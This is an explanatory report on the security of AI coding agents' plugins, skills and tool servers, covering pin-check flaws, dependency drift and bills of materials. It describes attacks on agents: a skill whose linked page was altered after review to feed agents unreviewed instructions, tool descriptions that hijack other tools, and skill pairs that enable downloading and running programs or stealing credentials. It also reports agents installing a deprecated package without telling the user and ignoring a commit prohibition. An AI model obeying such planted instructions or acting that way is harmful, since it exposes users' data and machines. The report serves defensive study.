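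An attacker did need control of the repository. According to AIR, the attacker could publish a useful plugin and wait for people to adopt it, or take over someone else's repository. As evidence that takeovers are common, AIR cites its earlier research, SkillJacking, which concerned 925 skills installed on about 134,000 agents. Help Net Security describes those skills as hijacked from their original maintainers, but Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, says in *Partnering with Air* that they relied on dead links, which AIR then registered itself. If Sequoia's account is right, SkillJacking is good evidence that skills depend on abandoned links but weaker evidence that attackers can seize whole repositories.

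### What the vendors did

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June.

| Agent | Response | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix on June 17 | 2.1.179 |
| Codex | AIR verified OpenAI's fix on August 12 | 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September | None |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on August 4 that it would not fix it | None |

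The nine notes in Anthropic's release covered matters such as connection drops and scrolling but not the pin check, so users who read them to decide whether to update had no reason to hurry. OpenAI's changelog, however, has an entry for the check. As of September 18, none of the vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier scanners use to look up known flaws. Digital Matters cites The Hacker News for this and found nothing to contradict it.

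GitHub runs both Copilot and a popular hosting service for repositories, and it replied that the hosting service already blocks the attack. According to the Italian site ilsoftware.it, the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere. Both are correct, but the researchers' point matters more for Copilot, because GitHub's block protects users whose plugins are hosted on GitHub, even without a patch, but not those whose marketplace points to another host.

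On September 27, Digital Matters found no sign of a patch in Copilot's changelog. GitHub (2026) announced stronger plugin and marketplace controls on October 28. In November it added a setting that lets administrators require Copilot's skills, tool servers and other extensions to be installed as plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. Restricting what people can install doesn't check whether the installed commit matches the pin, and it is unclear whether Copilot now makes that check. If it doesn't, a company that requires all extensions to be plugins relies on the pins more than before.

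Google had moved consumer users to a newer agent, Antigravity, in June. Antigravity has no plugin pins of this kind, so the attack has nothing to bypass, but its users also don't get the guarantee a pin was meant to provide. Anyone who stays on Gemini CLI remains exposed.

### A clean skill and a page that changed

Three months before Plugin4Shell became public, AIR showed that an attacker may not need to replace the reviewed file. Hoffman and Nevo built a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which they say took less than an hour to prepare. It interviewed the user about a brand and produced a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the skill's traces on GitHub, including the request to add it to a public collection, the review and the file itself.

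The file contained no harmful code. Its instructions were to consult Stitch's documentation, treat those pages as the final authority, and handle any installation without bothering the user. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same for a new tool. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which belonged to AIR, not Google. After the skill passed review, AIR changed the page at that address, and agents that used the skill then received instructions no reviewer had seen.

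Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, had marked the skill as safe. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram and claims it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The altered page was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. The file and its review are public, but the 26,000 figure is AIR's own count, and AIR sells protection against this kind of attack. Help Net Security writes that the skill spread before someone pulled it, yet Hoppe could still open the file on GitHub in late September. Perhaps one catalogue removed it and another did not.

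In the patient route into Plugin4Shell, an attacker publishes a good plugin and corrupts it later. The experiment is only partial evidence that this route works, although AIR now cites it as proof. It suggests that strangers can get a module widely installed, which the route requires. But AIR did not need to change the skill file after the review, so an agent with a perfect pin check would have accepted the skill every time.

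The linked page can change between review and use. A reviewer who had followed the link would have seen only that day's version, while the agent reads the page again whenever the skill runs. Scanning the skill daily, as ClawHub does, wouldn't detect a change to the page if the scan covers only the skill's own files.

### Fifteen versions of one fixed server

A module can also change because the software it depends on changes, even if no one attacks it or edits a page. In November 2026, James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight described a tool server that ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (packages of other people's code that a program needs to run) in five weeks, although its settings specified one fixed release throughout. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the software kit for the Model Context Protocol.

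Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* explains how this happened. The workstation used uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. The pin fixed the package's version, but the package accepted a range of versions for the libraries it required. Suppose version 2.1 of a server requires version 5 or newer of a date library. An installation on Monday gets 5.0. If the library's maker releases 5.1 on Wednesday, an installation on Thursday gets 5.1, even though the server is still version 2.1 and the hash of its own code is the same.

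The standard remedy is a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. One community server in Corelight's lab had one, but the launcher didn't use it. The launcher rebuilt the server's environment about once every two days and chose about 60 packages afresh each time. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from a stored copy, and the store held 19 separate builds of the same release.

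A hijacked package may be available for only minutes or hours before someone removes it, so frequent rebuilding makes a launcher more likely to fetch one. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, malicious software that spreads through package registries, attacked packages related to tool servers on PyPI and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants. The servers on Corelight's workstation would have been a valuable target because they could reach 11 management systems, among them the firewall, and connected to these over 1,600 times in one week.

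Corelight also examined 35 tool servers, drawn from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry at every launch, every installation or every build of a packaged image. Fetching at launch is more serious than fetching only at installation, because the server's code can change whenever it restarts, not just when someone reinstalls it. The sample was small and not random, so the proportion can't be generalized to all tool servers. Lagermann says every administrator he has talked to used at least one affected server. After he notified the maintainers, one vendor began repackaging its server, and a company that hosts an exchange for agents added the problem to its security review.

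In a further trial, Corelight froze five servers. It pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched the installed copy directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the list of installed packages matched the original every time. This was expected, since nothing was reinstalling packages, but the trial usefully showed that the servers could run without a launcher fetching packages for them.

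### Which hash, and when

In all three cases there was a hash that would have exposed the change, but it was a different hash in each.

| Case | What to hash | When to record it | When to compare it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin4Shell | The commit that is actually on the user's disk | When reviewers approve the plugin (this is the existing pin) | After every installation or update, before any of the code runs |
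| The test skill | Every outside page that the skill relies on | When reviewers read the page | Each time the agent fetches the page, before the text enters the context |
| Dependency drift | Every package the server needs, including the packages that those packages need | When reviewers approve the server | At every installation or rebuild, before the server starts |

None of these measures can replace another. The test skill's hash would have been the same before and after AIR changed the page. Corelight's server had the same version number in all 15 environments, so checking its commit would have found nothing wrong. A lock file does not protect an agent that has fetched the wrong commit, because the substitute code can include its own lock file.

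Checking commits and packages is easy, since the tools already exist. Outside pages are harder to check. A hash check on a live documentation page would fail whenever its owner corrected a spelling mistake, and users would soon ignore the warning. Copying the documentation into the skill's folder, where the skill's own hash covers it, would usually be better. The copy will go out of date, though, and if it includes an instruction to install the latest version of some software, that software needs a hash too. Some skills also need to read pages that change. If the freight company's skill looked up the customs office's daily notices, nobody could approve their hashes in advance, and the company would have to limit what the agent may do after reading them.

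A pin also has to refer to something that doesn't change. Docker, whose software packages programs so that they run the same way on different computers, now ties each local tool server in its registry to a specific commit. It warns that a reference such as "latest" would build whatever code was there at build time. The commit fixes only the server's own code, so to fix the dependencies as well, the build has to use a lock file or users have to keep running the same finished image.

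### What freezing costs

A frozen server keeps its old flaws. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the ones the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. Lagermann recommends regular maintenance. He has the servers he maintains reviewed for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if the review finds one. This is sensible for someone whose job is to maintain tool servers, but it would be a lot of work for a freight company.

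Old versions can also stay in use without anyone deciding to freeze them. Researchers at Glow Labs studied sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested tool servers whose developers had abandoned them. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have supplied the package's name from the model's training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). Because every session studied involved an abandoned server, the figure doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. But npm, the JavaScript registry, has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the abandoned packages since July 2025.

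Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst, in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser, could let an attacker run any command on the user's machine. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not repair it. In one session the agent looked the package up, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. A hash check would have passed, because the package is exactly what its publisher released.

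William Woodruff, as summarised in the newsletter tl;dr sec, proposes a middle course in which users wait a week or two before accepting a new version. Security companies catch the vast majority of malicious packages within about a week, so users who wait avoid most of them. The delay would also hold back urgent fixes, so a company would need to make exceptions for those.

Waiting probably works better for ordinary packages than for skills. Researchers caught the Paperclip impostor's PyPI packages within hours, but its skills stayed up for weeks. Waiting also can't help when an outside page changes without a new version number.

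A company that makes exceptions for urgent repairs also has to hear about them. Plugin4Shell had no CVE number when AIR published it, and neither did the flaws that Glow Labs found. A company that unfreezes its modules only when a scanner reports a known vulnerability would have missed both.

### Servers whose code nobody outside can check

None of the three hashes can verify the exchange-rate server, because it runs on the data firm's machines and the freight company never receives the program. The company has no commit to compare with a pin and no packages to lock. It receives the server's answers but can't approve them in advance, because the rates are supposed to change every day. Red Hat notes that an operator can change what such a server returns without making a commit, passing a review or triggering automated tests. If Ox Security's figures are representative, about two thirds of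 tool servers run on their publishers' machines.

The company can still hash the server's list of tools, and a small scanner on PyPI automates this, but this check would not detect false rates.

A malicious server may also be able to run code on a user's computer, as well as return false answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* describes a flaw in the coding agent OpenCode that could let a remote server do this on Windows while the agent was logging in. Pillar Security found the flaw and reported it to OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, at the end of August. Anomaly replied that malicious tool servers were "outside their threat model". It repaired the flaw on September 28 but, according to Pillar Security, published no advisory.

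So the freight company should keep its agent up to date and give the exchange-rate server only the access it needs. It can also compare each day's rates with those published by a central bank, and stop the agent if they differ by more than a small margin. This would catch a badly wrong rate, whichever program produced it.

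## Skills that are allowed singly but unsafe together

Modules that each obey a rule alone can break it together, even if every module is the approved version from the right publisher. Suppose the freight company doesn't want its agent to be able to both read company files and send data to outside addresses, because such an agent could leak customer records. A reviewer approves a skill that reads invoices and adds up the duties owed, since it sends nothing, and the company installs it. A month later the company adds a skill that posts delivery updates to customers' websites, which a reviewer approved because it reads no files. The agent can now both read company files and send data outside.

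*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often skills on ClawHub are allowed singly but unsafe together, then tested whether models would act on the unsafe combinations.

### Counting risky pairs

They describe each skill by the powers it appears to give an agent. There are eight: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, accepting network connections, reading environment variables (settings that programs share, often including passwords), starting other programs, using credentials, and reading system information. Their policy forbids ten combinations of two or three powers. If $\text{Cap}(s)$ is the set of powers of skill $s$, an installed set $S$ breaks the policy when some forbidden combination $F$ satisfies

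$$F \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S} \text{Cap}(s).$$

The freight company's rule forbids the combination $F = \{\text{read}, \text{send}\}$. The invoice skill has only "read" and the delivery skill has only "send", so neither contains $F$, but their union does. The same rule applies to a single skill and to a whole set.

Wang and colleagues tried to download all 5,128 skills their crawler found on ClawHub and obtained 1,520. Of these, 869 broke the policy on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, of which 47,075 (22.25%) broke the policy together.

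The 22.25% greatly overstates the danger, because the scanner infers powers from text patterns. A web address in a skill's code can count as sending data, and a sentence such as "no API keys needed" can count as using credentials. When a language model independently labelled 50 of the skills, it agreed with the scanner about file reading barely more often than expected by chance.

The researchers therefore checked 200 of the scanner's hits, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models judged each hit, and then a person decided whether the skills really had those powers and could plausibly cause the harm. This review confirmed 39 hits as valid. After weighting by how common each combination is, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of all hits are valid, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

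One pair can produce several hits, so this figure isn't a share of pairs. If flagged pairs are valid at the same rate as hits, about 4% of the 211,575 pairs, or roughly 8,600, are risky.

The estimate depends heavily on the combination in the freight example, reading files plus sending data. It appeared in 72% of the flagged pairs, but only two of its 20 sampled hits were confirmed. Three more confirmed hits would have raised the overall figure from 18.2% to about 24.6%. The person who made the final decisions saw the models' answers first and never overruled them when the models agreed with each other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the result.

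### The models complied most often with no skills

For the follow-up runs, the researchers mostly used a "dropper", a sequence in which the agent downloads a program, saves it and runs it. They put the text of two skills that together made this possible into the model's instructions and asked for the sequence directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and the command to run the file in 36. The researchers recorded only the commands, not whether they worked. In a cleaner rerun with nine trials per model, Haiku issued the full sequence every time, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

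Haiku's 39 out of 39 does not by itself prove that the combined skills were dangerous. In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the request the same and changed only the skills, using six DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models with three runs each.

| Skills in the model's instructions | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the dropper pair | 12 of 18 |
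| The other skill from the pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The dropper pair | 11 of 18 |

The dropper pair did not make compliance more likely. The models complied most often when they had no skills, so compliance in this test depended on the request and each model's tendency to carry it out. It isn't clear why skills lowered compliance. Perhaps any long text about other work made the models treat the request as out of place, though with only 18 runs per row, chance may explain part of the difference.

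The experiment also left little room for the pair of skills to make a difference. In the Claude runs, the agent had a shell, which can run any command, and the researchers had turned off its permission prompts. A shell can download, save and run a file without any skill, so the two skills gave the agent no new abilities. In the control, the models had no tools, and the researchers scored only their written replies.

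Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination of skills determines which powers are within the agent's reach, and that whether it uses them depends on the model. I think the first claim holds only if the agent's powers come from its skills, and often they don't. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent's own permission settings determine what it may do, and that the list of tools a skill declares doesn't limit the agent. If the freight company's agent has an unrestricted shell, rejecting the delivery skill won't stop it from sending files.

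However, the control doesn't show that combinations are harmless. It tested an openly harmful request, whereas the freight company has more reason to worry about the agent moving data from one skill to another while handling an innocent request. The control also didn't include the Claude models, so it can't show how much the pair contributed to Haiku's result.

### Harm along a path

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, look at what passes between skills instead of adding up their powers. They call a sequence of skills that an agent uses in one task a path, and write the risk of a path $\pi$ in a given context $h$ as

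$$r_\pi(h) = a_\pi(h)\, q_\pi(h).$$

Here $a$ is the probability that the agent follows the path, and $q$ is the probability that harm results if it does. Neither can be calculated from a list of permissions. If the company's agent passes invoice data to the delivery skill in one task out of 50, and half of those cases leak something, the risk is 1% per task.

The main experiment used 150 pairs of skills in a simulated environment. In each pair, one skill finds a target, such as a file or a device, and the other can change it. When the agent had both skills and a neutrally worded task, it took the harmful action in 33.6% of runs, averaged over nine models. The rate was 0% with only the finding skill and 1.4% with only the acting skill. But a run counted as harmful only if the agent acted on the target that the finding skill had found, so runs with one skill could hardly count as harmful whatever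 the model did.

The differences between models are more informative, because every model had the same pairs of skills. Under the neutral wording, Claude Opus 4.5 never completed the harmful path, while GPT-5.4 completed it in 4.4% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 48.1% and DeepSeek-V4 in 91.5%. In these runs, the harm required both the combination of skills and a model that would connect them.

In another test, a reviewing skill endorsed a harmful skill before the agent decided whether to install it. The average rate of harmful installations across five models rose from 1.1% to 83.9%, though Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 25.2%. The increase shows that agents can treat a wrong review as permission, but the installed skill was harmful by itself, so a competent review of that skill alone could have caught it.

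The remaining test concerned approvals. Ten models decided whether to approve risky requests after receiving various kinds of context, and Xie and colleagues report that approvals rose from 15.7% with unrelated context to 27.0% with related context. This is weaker evidence about combined skills than it seems, because the related context was only an ordinary description of the task, with no output from another skill. On a stricter subset of 52 cases, they also tried plain findings from another skill:

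| Context before the decision | Risky requests approved (%) |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 14.6 |
| Related task description, no other skill | 35.1 |
| Plain findings from another skill | 18.4 |
| Strong advice from another skill | 39.6 |

Plain findings raised approvals by less than four points over unrelated text. The task description alone raised them by more than 20.

### Safe wholes have safe parts, but not the reverse

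Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Runaway Reaction* that every skill in a safe combination is itself safe, but that safe skills can form an unsafe combination. They give each skill $s$ a set of capabilities $C(s)$. Its capability space $\mathcal{G}(s)$ contains every ordered sequence that an agent can build from those capabilities, using each at most once. The space of two skills together, $\mathcal{G}(s_1 \oplus s_2)$, contains every such sequence built from $C(s_1) \cup C(s_2)$. A skill or a combination is safe if its whole space lies inside $\mathcal{Q}$, the fixed set of safe sequences.

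The proof is short. Any sequence that uses only the capabilities of $s_1$ can also be built from the larger set, so

$$\mathcal{G}(s_1) \subseteq \mathcal{G}(s_1 \oplus s_2) \subseteq \mathcal{Q}$$

whenever the combination is safe. The same argument works for $s_2$.

A counterexample disproves the reverse. The invoice skill's space contains only "read", and the delivery skill's contains only "send". Together they also allow "read, then send" and "send, then read". If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains everything except "read, then send", each skill is safe but the combination isn't. A reviewer who examines the skills one at a time won't see the unsafe sequence, because neither skill's space contains it.

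The number of new sequences grows quickly. Two skills with three different capabilities each have 15 sequences apiece, but together they have 1,956.

Spera had already proved a related result in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), for systems in which two capabilities together enable another that neither enables alone. Wang and colleagues used that work to justify judging the installed set of skills rather than each skill separately.

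The new theorem follows almost immediately from its definitions, so its usefulness depends on whether they fit real agents. Under these definitions, adding a skill never removes anything the agent can do. But skills are largely instructions, and an instruction can forbid an action. If the company added a skill requiring the agent to ask a person before sending any file, a sending skill that was unsafe alone might become acceptable. The definitions also classify each sequence as always safe or always unsafe, so "read, then send" would be forbidden even when the agent is sending an invoice to the customer who asked for it. They don't include the probability that an agent will carry out any sequence.

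From 4,000 public skills, Zhou and colleagues selected 560 pairs whose functions suited one of eight attacks. A pair for stealing credentials might combine a skill that loads passwords and keys from a settings file with one that sends whatever it receives to a web address. The researchers ran the pairs with the OpenClaw agent in an isolated environment and counted an attack as successful only when the harmful effect occurred.

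With unmodified skills, the attacks succeeded in 27.9% of cases on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% on GPT-4o-mini. The prompts in these runs helped connect the two skills. For credential theft, the prompt told the agent to review the settings file, then use the sending skill for a connection test and report only pass or fail. When the researchers had both skills automatically rewritten to make the attacks work, the rates rose to 73.8% and 32.1%, but the rewritten skills were deliberately malicious.

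A comparison using prompts that requested only an innocent task is more relevant to ordinary use. Unmodified pairs chosen to suit an attack caused the harm in 17.0% of cases, compared with 3.1% for pairs chosen at random. The choice of skills therefore mattered here, unlike in Wang and colleagues' control. The two results are compatible, because the outcome of an openly harmful request may depend mostly on whether the model refuses, and that of an innocent request more on what the skills lead the agent to do. But Zhou and colleagues report no runs without skills, so their results don't show how often the agent would have caused the same harm anyway.

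### Descriptions that interfere with other tools

Modules can also affect one another without adding any powers, because their descriptions share the model's context. A sentence in one tool server's description can change how the model uses a tool from another server.

Suppose the exchange-rate server's description included an instruction to copy a certain address on every email. The agent might follow it the next time it emailed a customer through a separate, trustworthy mail server. The mail server would do what the agent requested, and the log would show an extra recipient but no call to the exchange-rate server, so an investigator would naturally start with the wrong module. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, calls this cross-server tool shadowing and notes that instructions hidden in a tool's results can have the same effect.

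Gandhi and colleagues credit the security company Invariant Labs with showing that a malicious tool description could change how an agent uses a trusted tool from another server. *MCPXKIT* (2025) later measured attacks of this kind and found success rates above 70%. When the malicious tool's description claimed that another tool was out of date, the agent used the malicious tool instead over 80% of the time. Newer models may resist these attacks better.

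A reviewer is more likely to catch a suspicious instruction in a tool's description than a forbidden pair of permissions, because the evidence is all in one place. For example, a currency tool's description shouldn't need to mention email. Hashing the list of tools would reveal an instruction added after the review, but not one that was there from the beginning.

Harmless descriptions also interfere with each other. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, reconstructed the skills that Claude Code would load in 20,947 public code repositories. They estimate that nearly one in four installed skills does the same job as another skill installed alongside it. The model has to choose between them using only their names and descriptions.

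In controlled runs, adding a similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an unrelated skill. The agent completed just as many tasks, so an ordinary test of task completion would not have revealed the change. But the two skills often had different rules. In one case, a project's skill for saving handover notes forbade the agent to commit anything to the project's history. After the researchers installed a similar skill, the agent used the new skill and committed the work.

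The theorem in *Runaway Reaction* doesn't cover this case, since the new skill made the agent disregard a prohibition and added no dangerous power. The problem was also hard to notice, because when a similar skill replaced the original, the agent's final reply named the skill it had used in only 0.9% of runs. Yan and colleagues found a simple remedy for known pairs, which was to block the agent's first attempt to read the similar skill. The agent then switched to the original in 96% of cases.

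### Fifty million pairs, or twenty

No registry can test all its modules together in advance. With 10,000 modules there are

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000$$

pairs, and running each for one minute on a single machine would take 95 years. There are also about 167 billion groups of three. Real catalogues are larger still. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted 24,135 tool servers in one registry, which make about 291 million pairs.

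That is too many pairs to run an agent on each one, but a computer can compare two short lists of permissions in almost no time. More importantly, no agent has 10,000 modules installed. A company with 20 skills has 190 pairs, and a 21st skill adds only 20 more, which the company can check when it installs the skill.

Wang and colleagues propose a check of this kind. It combines the powers of all the installed skills with those of the new one and looks for forbidden combinations that weren't there before. It blocks the most serious ones and warns about the rest. A second step lists the installed skills that form a forbidden pair with the new one, so that a person can judge whether the danger is real. The two steps together took less than a millisecond, even with all 1,520 skills.

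Checking the combined capabilities of the whole set can catch dangers that checking pairs would miss. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 tool servers for an attack that needs three capabilities: taking in outside text, reaching private data and sending data out. It found 370 servers with at least one tool useful for the attack, but only two with all three capabilities. If three servers each supply a different one, the attack becomes possible even though every pair passes the check. If the whole set contains no forbidden combination, neither does any smaller group within it. This is the safe half of Zhou and colleagues' theorem, and it means the company doesn't need to check each subset.

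Even a small installed set deserves the check, because slight risks accumulate. Xie and colleagues approximate the chance that at least one of $N$ paths causes harm as

$$R = 1 - (1 - \bar{r})^N,$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average risk of a path. Twenty skills can follow one another in 380 ordered pairs. At an average risk of one in a thousand, $R$ is about 32%. The formula treats the paths as if they failed independently, which real ones don't, so it is only a rough guide.

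The quick check becomes less useful as the set grows. More than half of the ClawHub skills violated Wang and colleagues' policy on their own, so installing a few ordinary skills can give an agent several forbidden combinations. Once the company has accepted an agent that can read files and send data, the quick check won't flag that combination again, even if the next skill sends data somewhere much less trustworthy.

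The permissions also have to be right. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify would help, because it can prove, within its model of how skills work, that a skill cannot exceed the powers it declares. But this guarantee covers each skill separately, so the invoice and delivery skills could both satisfy it and still form a forbidden pair.

Gandhi and colleagues' scanner also looks for a route between the skills, and can find, for example, that one skill writes to a file or folder that another reads. Language models then look for less obvious links and check the evidence for each suspected route. Gandhi and colleagues describe a backup skill that copies login keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder to a public clipboard service. A web page with hidden instructions could lead the agent to run one after the other.

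Among 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories, the scanner found only two such combinations. One connected a skill that retrieves past conversations to a skill that sends Slack messages, and the other could disclose an access token through a feed monitor and a diagnostic skill. Gandhi and colleagues built working attacks for both. The scanner found far fewer combinations than the roughly 8,600 pairs that Wang and colleagues project, partly because showing a route is much harder than adding up permissions. The scanner may also have missed some. It detected 99.6% of the risky sets in Xie and colleagues' benchmark, but researchers had built those sets around a few known mechanisms.

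A scan of files can't fully predict what an agent will do with them. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) recorded 144 commands that an agent ran while following the documentation of 39 skills. Of these commands, 34.7% had a type of consequence that none of the code examples in the skill's documentation had. Taneja and Weber used only one agent, and they work for a company that was testing its own method of controlling agents' actions. Still, the result fits what Wang and colleagues' control suggests about the model's part in the outcome.

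Checking permissions also won't reveal descriptions that interfere with each other, or a change in a remote server's program. The freight company should repeat the check whenever a module or a tool list changes, and it should also limit the agent itself. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring a person to approve any transfer of data from a file-reading skill to an unrelated skill that uses the network. The company could also run the delivery skill in a separate agent that has no access to the invoices and receives only the shipment number and its status.

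## Writing a bill of materials for a composite agent

The freight company needs a current list of everything in its agent so that it can repeat its checks whenever a module changes. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list that gives each component's publisher, version and origin. The US government published the minimum contents of a bill of materials for ordinary software in 2021, and governments have since extended the idea to AI. The ingredients of a merged model are hard to list because the merged file doesn't contain them as separate parts.

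### Formats, signatures and build statements

The two widely used formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, according to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies. Both formats now have fields for AI. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, a model card that covers details such as training data and limitations, and a pedigree that lists the models a component descends from. SPDX 3 has an AI profile with similar fields, including one for whether the system can act without a person.

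Anyone can write a bill of materials, so other records tie claims to particular files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) model-signing scheme hashes the files in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A build attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file. The in-toto framework defines its general form as a claim about a file identified by its hash. Under SLSA, a set of rules for secure builds, the claim should include the system that ran the build, the settings and the inputs. Red Hat explains that trusted publishing, which npm and PyPI offer, proves who triggered a release, while SLSA is meant to prove what built it.

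| Record | What it identifies | Who signs it | What is optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX or SPDX list | Components and how they are related | Whoever writes the list, if anyone | Hashes, ancestors, most AI fields and the signature |
| OpenSSF model signature | The files in a model's folder | Usually the model's publisher | Signing at all; the signer can also exclude files |
| SLSA statement in in-toto form | A finished file and the system that built it | The build system | The list of inputs |
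| Agent Plugins 1.0 manifest | A plugin, by name | Nobody | Version, author, repository and licence |

Agent Plugins 1.0 is a common package format for skills and tool-server settings. GitHub, AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published it on August 6, 2026, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), and Google joined as a core maintainer the same day. Before then, publishers had to maintain a separate manifest (the file that describes a plugin) for each agent.

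The Agent Plugins specification requires only two fields in the manifest, the plugin's name and the version of the format it follows. The author's name is free text that nobody verifies. The list of permitted fields is closed and includes no hash or signature. If a publisher adds either, the agent must report the extra field and otherwise ignore it.

The missing hash is less of a flaw than it seems, because a manifest can't contain its own folder's hash: writing it in would change the folder. The natural place for the hash is the marketplace's catalogue, as with the pins in Plugin4Shell, but version 1.0 doesn't define a catalogue. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* explains that the format leaves installation, distribution and policy to each agent. One project, Apache Magpie, therefore treats a signed source release on Apache's own site as the official version and its marketplace entries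 as a convenience. Someone who installs from the marketplace gets whatever checks that marketplace provides.

### A record for the freight company's agent

Suppose the vendor now packages its customs skill and the address of the exchange-rate server in a plugin. In the example record below, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a real model, but the other modules, the version numbers and all the hashes are invented.

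| Line | Component | Publisher | Version | Hash | Made from or contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 3.1 | 3fa1… | Training data not listed |
| 2 | Tariff adapter | University group | 1.2 | b8c4… | Trained on line 1 |
| 3 | Letters adapter | Hobbyist | Unknown | 5e97… | Trained on line 1 |
| 4 | Merged model | Freight company | 4 | 7d20… | Lines 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Customs skill | Software vendor | 2.0 | c613… | Instructions and one script |
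| 6 | Customs plugin | Software vendor | 2.0.1 | 90ee… | Line 5 and the address of line 7 |
| 7 | Exchange-rate server | Data firm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

CISA and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) have each published a list of suggested elements to record. CISA's list is for all software. The G7 list adds 50 elements for AI in seven groups: the record itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The next table assumes a reader who has the record and access to the files it names.

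| Line | The reader can check | The reader has to trust the publisher about | Neither list has a specific element for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Base model | Whether the file matches Meta's hash | The training data | Whether its refusals survive the merge |
| 2 and 3. Adapters | Whether the files match, and which base their settings name | The training data, and whether the named base is the true one | The size of their changes to the weights |
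| 4. Merged model | Whether the file has changed since the company hashed it | Which adapters the company merged | The merge rule and strengths |
| 5. Skill | Whether the folder matches, and what its instructions are | Who wrote it | The outside pages it sends the agent to |
| 6. Plugin | Whether the folder matches, and which server address it contains | The author, version and licence | Which agents install it and how they check it |
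| 7. Server | Whether its list of tools matches a saved copy | The program and its data | Changes to the program between two calls |

The guidance conflicts on whom to list as the publisher on line 4. CISA advises naming only one producer for each component, which here would be the freight company. The G7 list allows several, including the companies that trained or fine-tuned the model. The G7 rule is more useful for a merged model, because with a single name, anyone who read only line 4 wouldn't learn that Meta, the university group and the hobbyist had contributed. The company can satisfy both by naming itself on line 4 and giving each ingredient its own line, as it does here.

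CISA's guidance permits a list to exclude files that aren't code, so the company could leave out most of the skill, including SKILL.md, which is plain text. Yet in Liu and colleagues' study of malicious skills, more than four fifths of the flaws were in that file. CISA does allow a list to include security-relevant files such as configuration, and a list of an agent's components should include its instructions too. Bhardwaj proposes a bill of materials for skills, in CycloneDX form, that records each skill's hash, resolved dependencies and declared permissions. The company could then run the check for forbidden combinations of permissions directly from the list.

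Line 6 covers the plugin's folder but not necessarily every program the plugin starts. If the vendor added a local tool server and gave its command as a bare name such as `npx`, the agent would search the user's computer for that program. The specification also lets a plugin keep installed packages in a separate data folder that survives updates. The hash on line 6 would not cover that program or those packages.

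The unknowns on line 7 are still worth writing down. CISA asks the author of a list to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. The freight company doesn't have the server's hash. If the data firm left the hash out of its own list, it would have to declare the hash withheld, and a customer could reasonably treat the list as incomplete. CISA also acknowledges that hosted software can change so often that a new list for each change might overwhelm both sides.

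The company can record the part of the server that its agent sees. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that naming the package isn't enough, because a server's tool names, descriptions and input schemas influence what the agent does. It proposes a list that includes them, along with any especially risky inputs and any steps that require approval.

This illustration omits the program that runs the agent, its system prompt and its permission settings, which a complete record would also include. The G7 group considered adding an element for how independently a system can act but decided against it, partly because countries may handle the matter in other ways. Two agents with the same seven components could therefore have the same record even if only one of them asks a person before sending a file.

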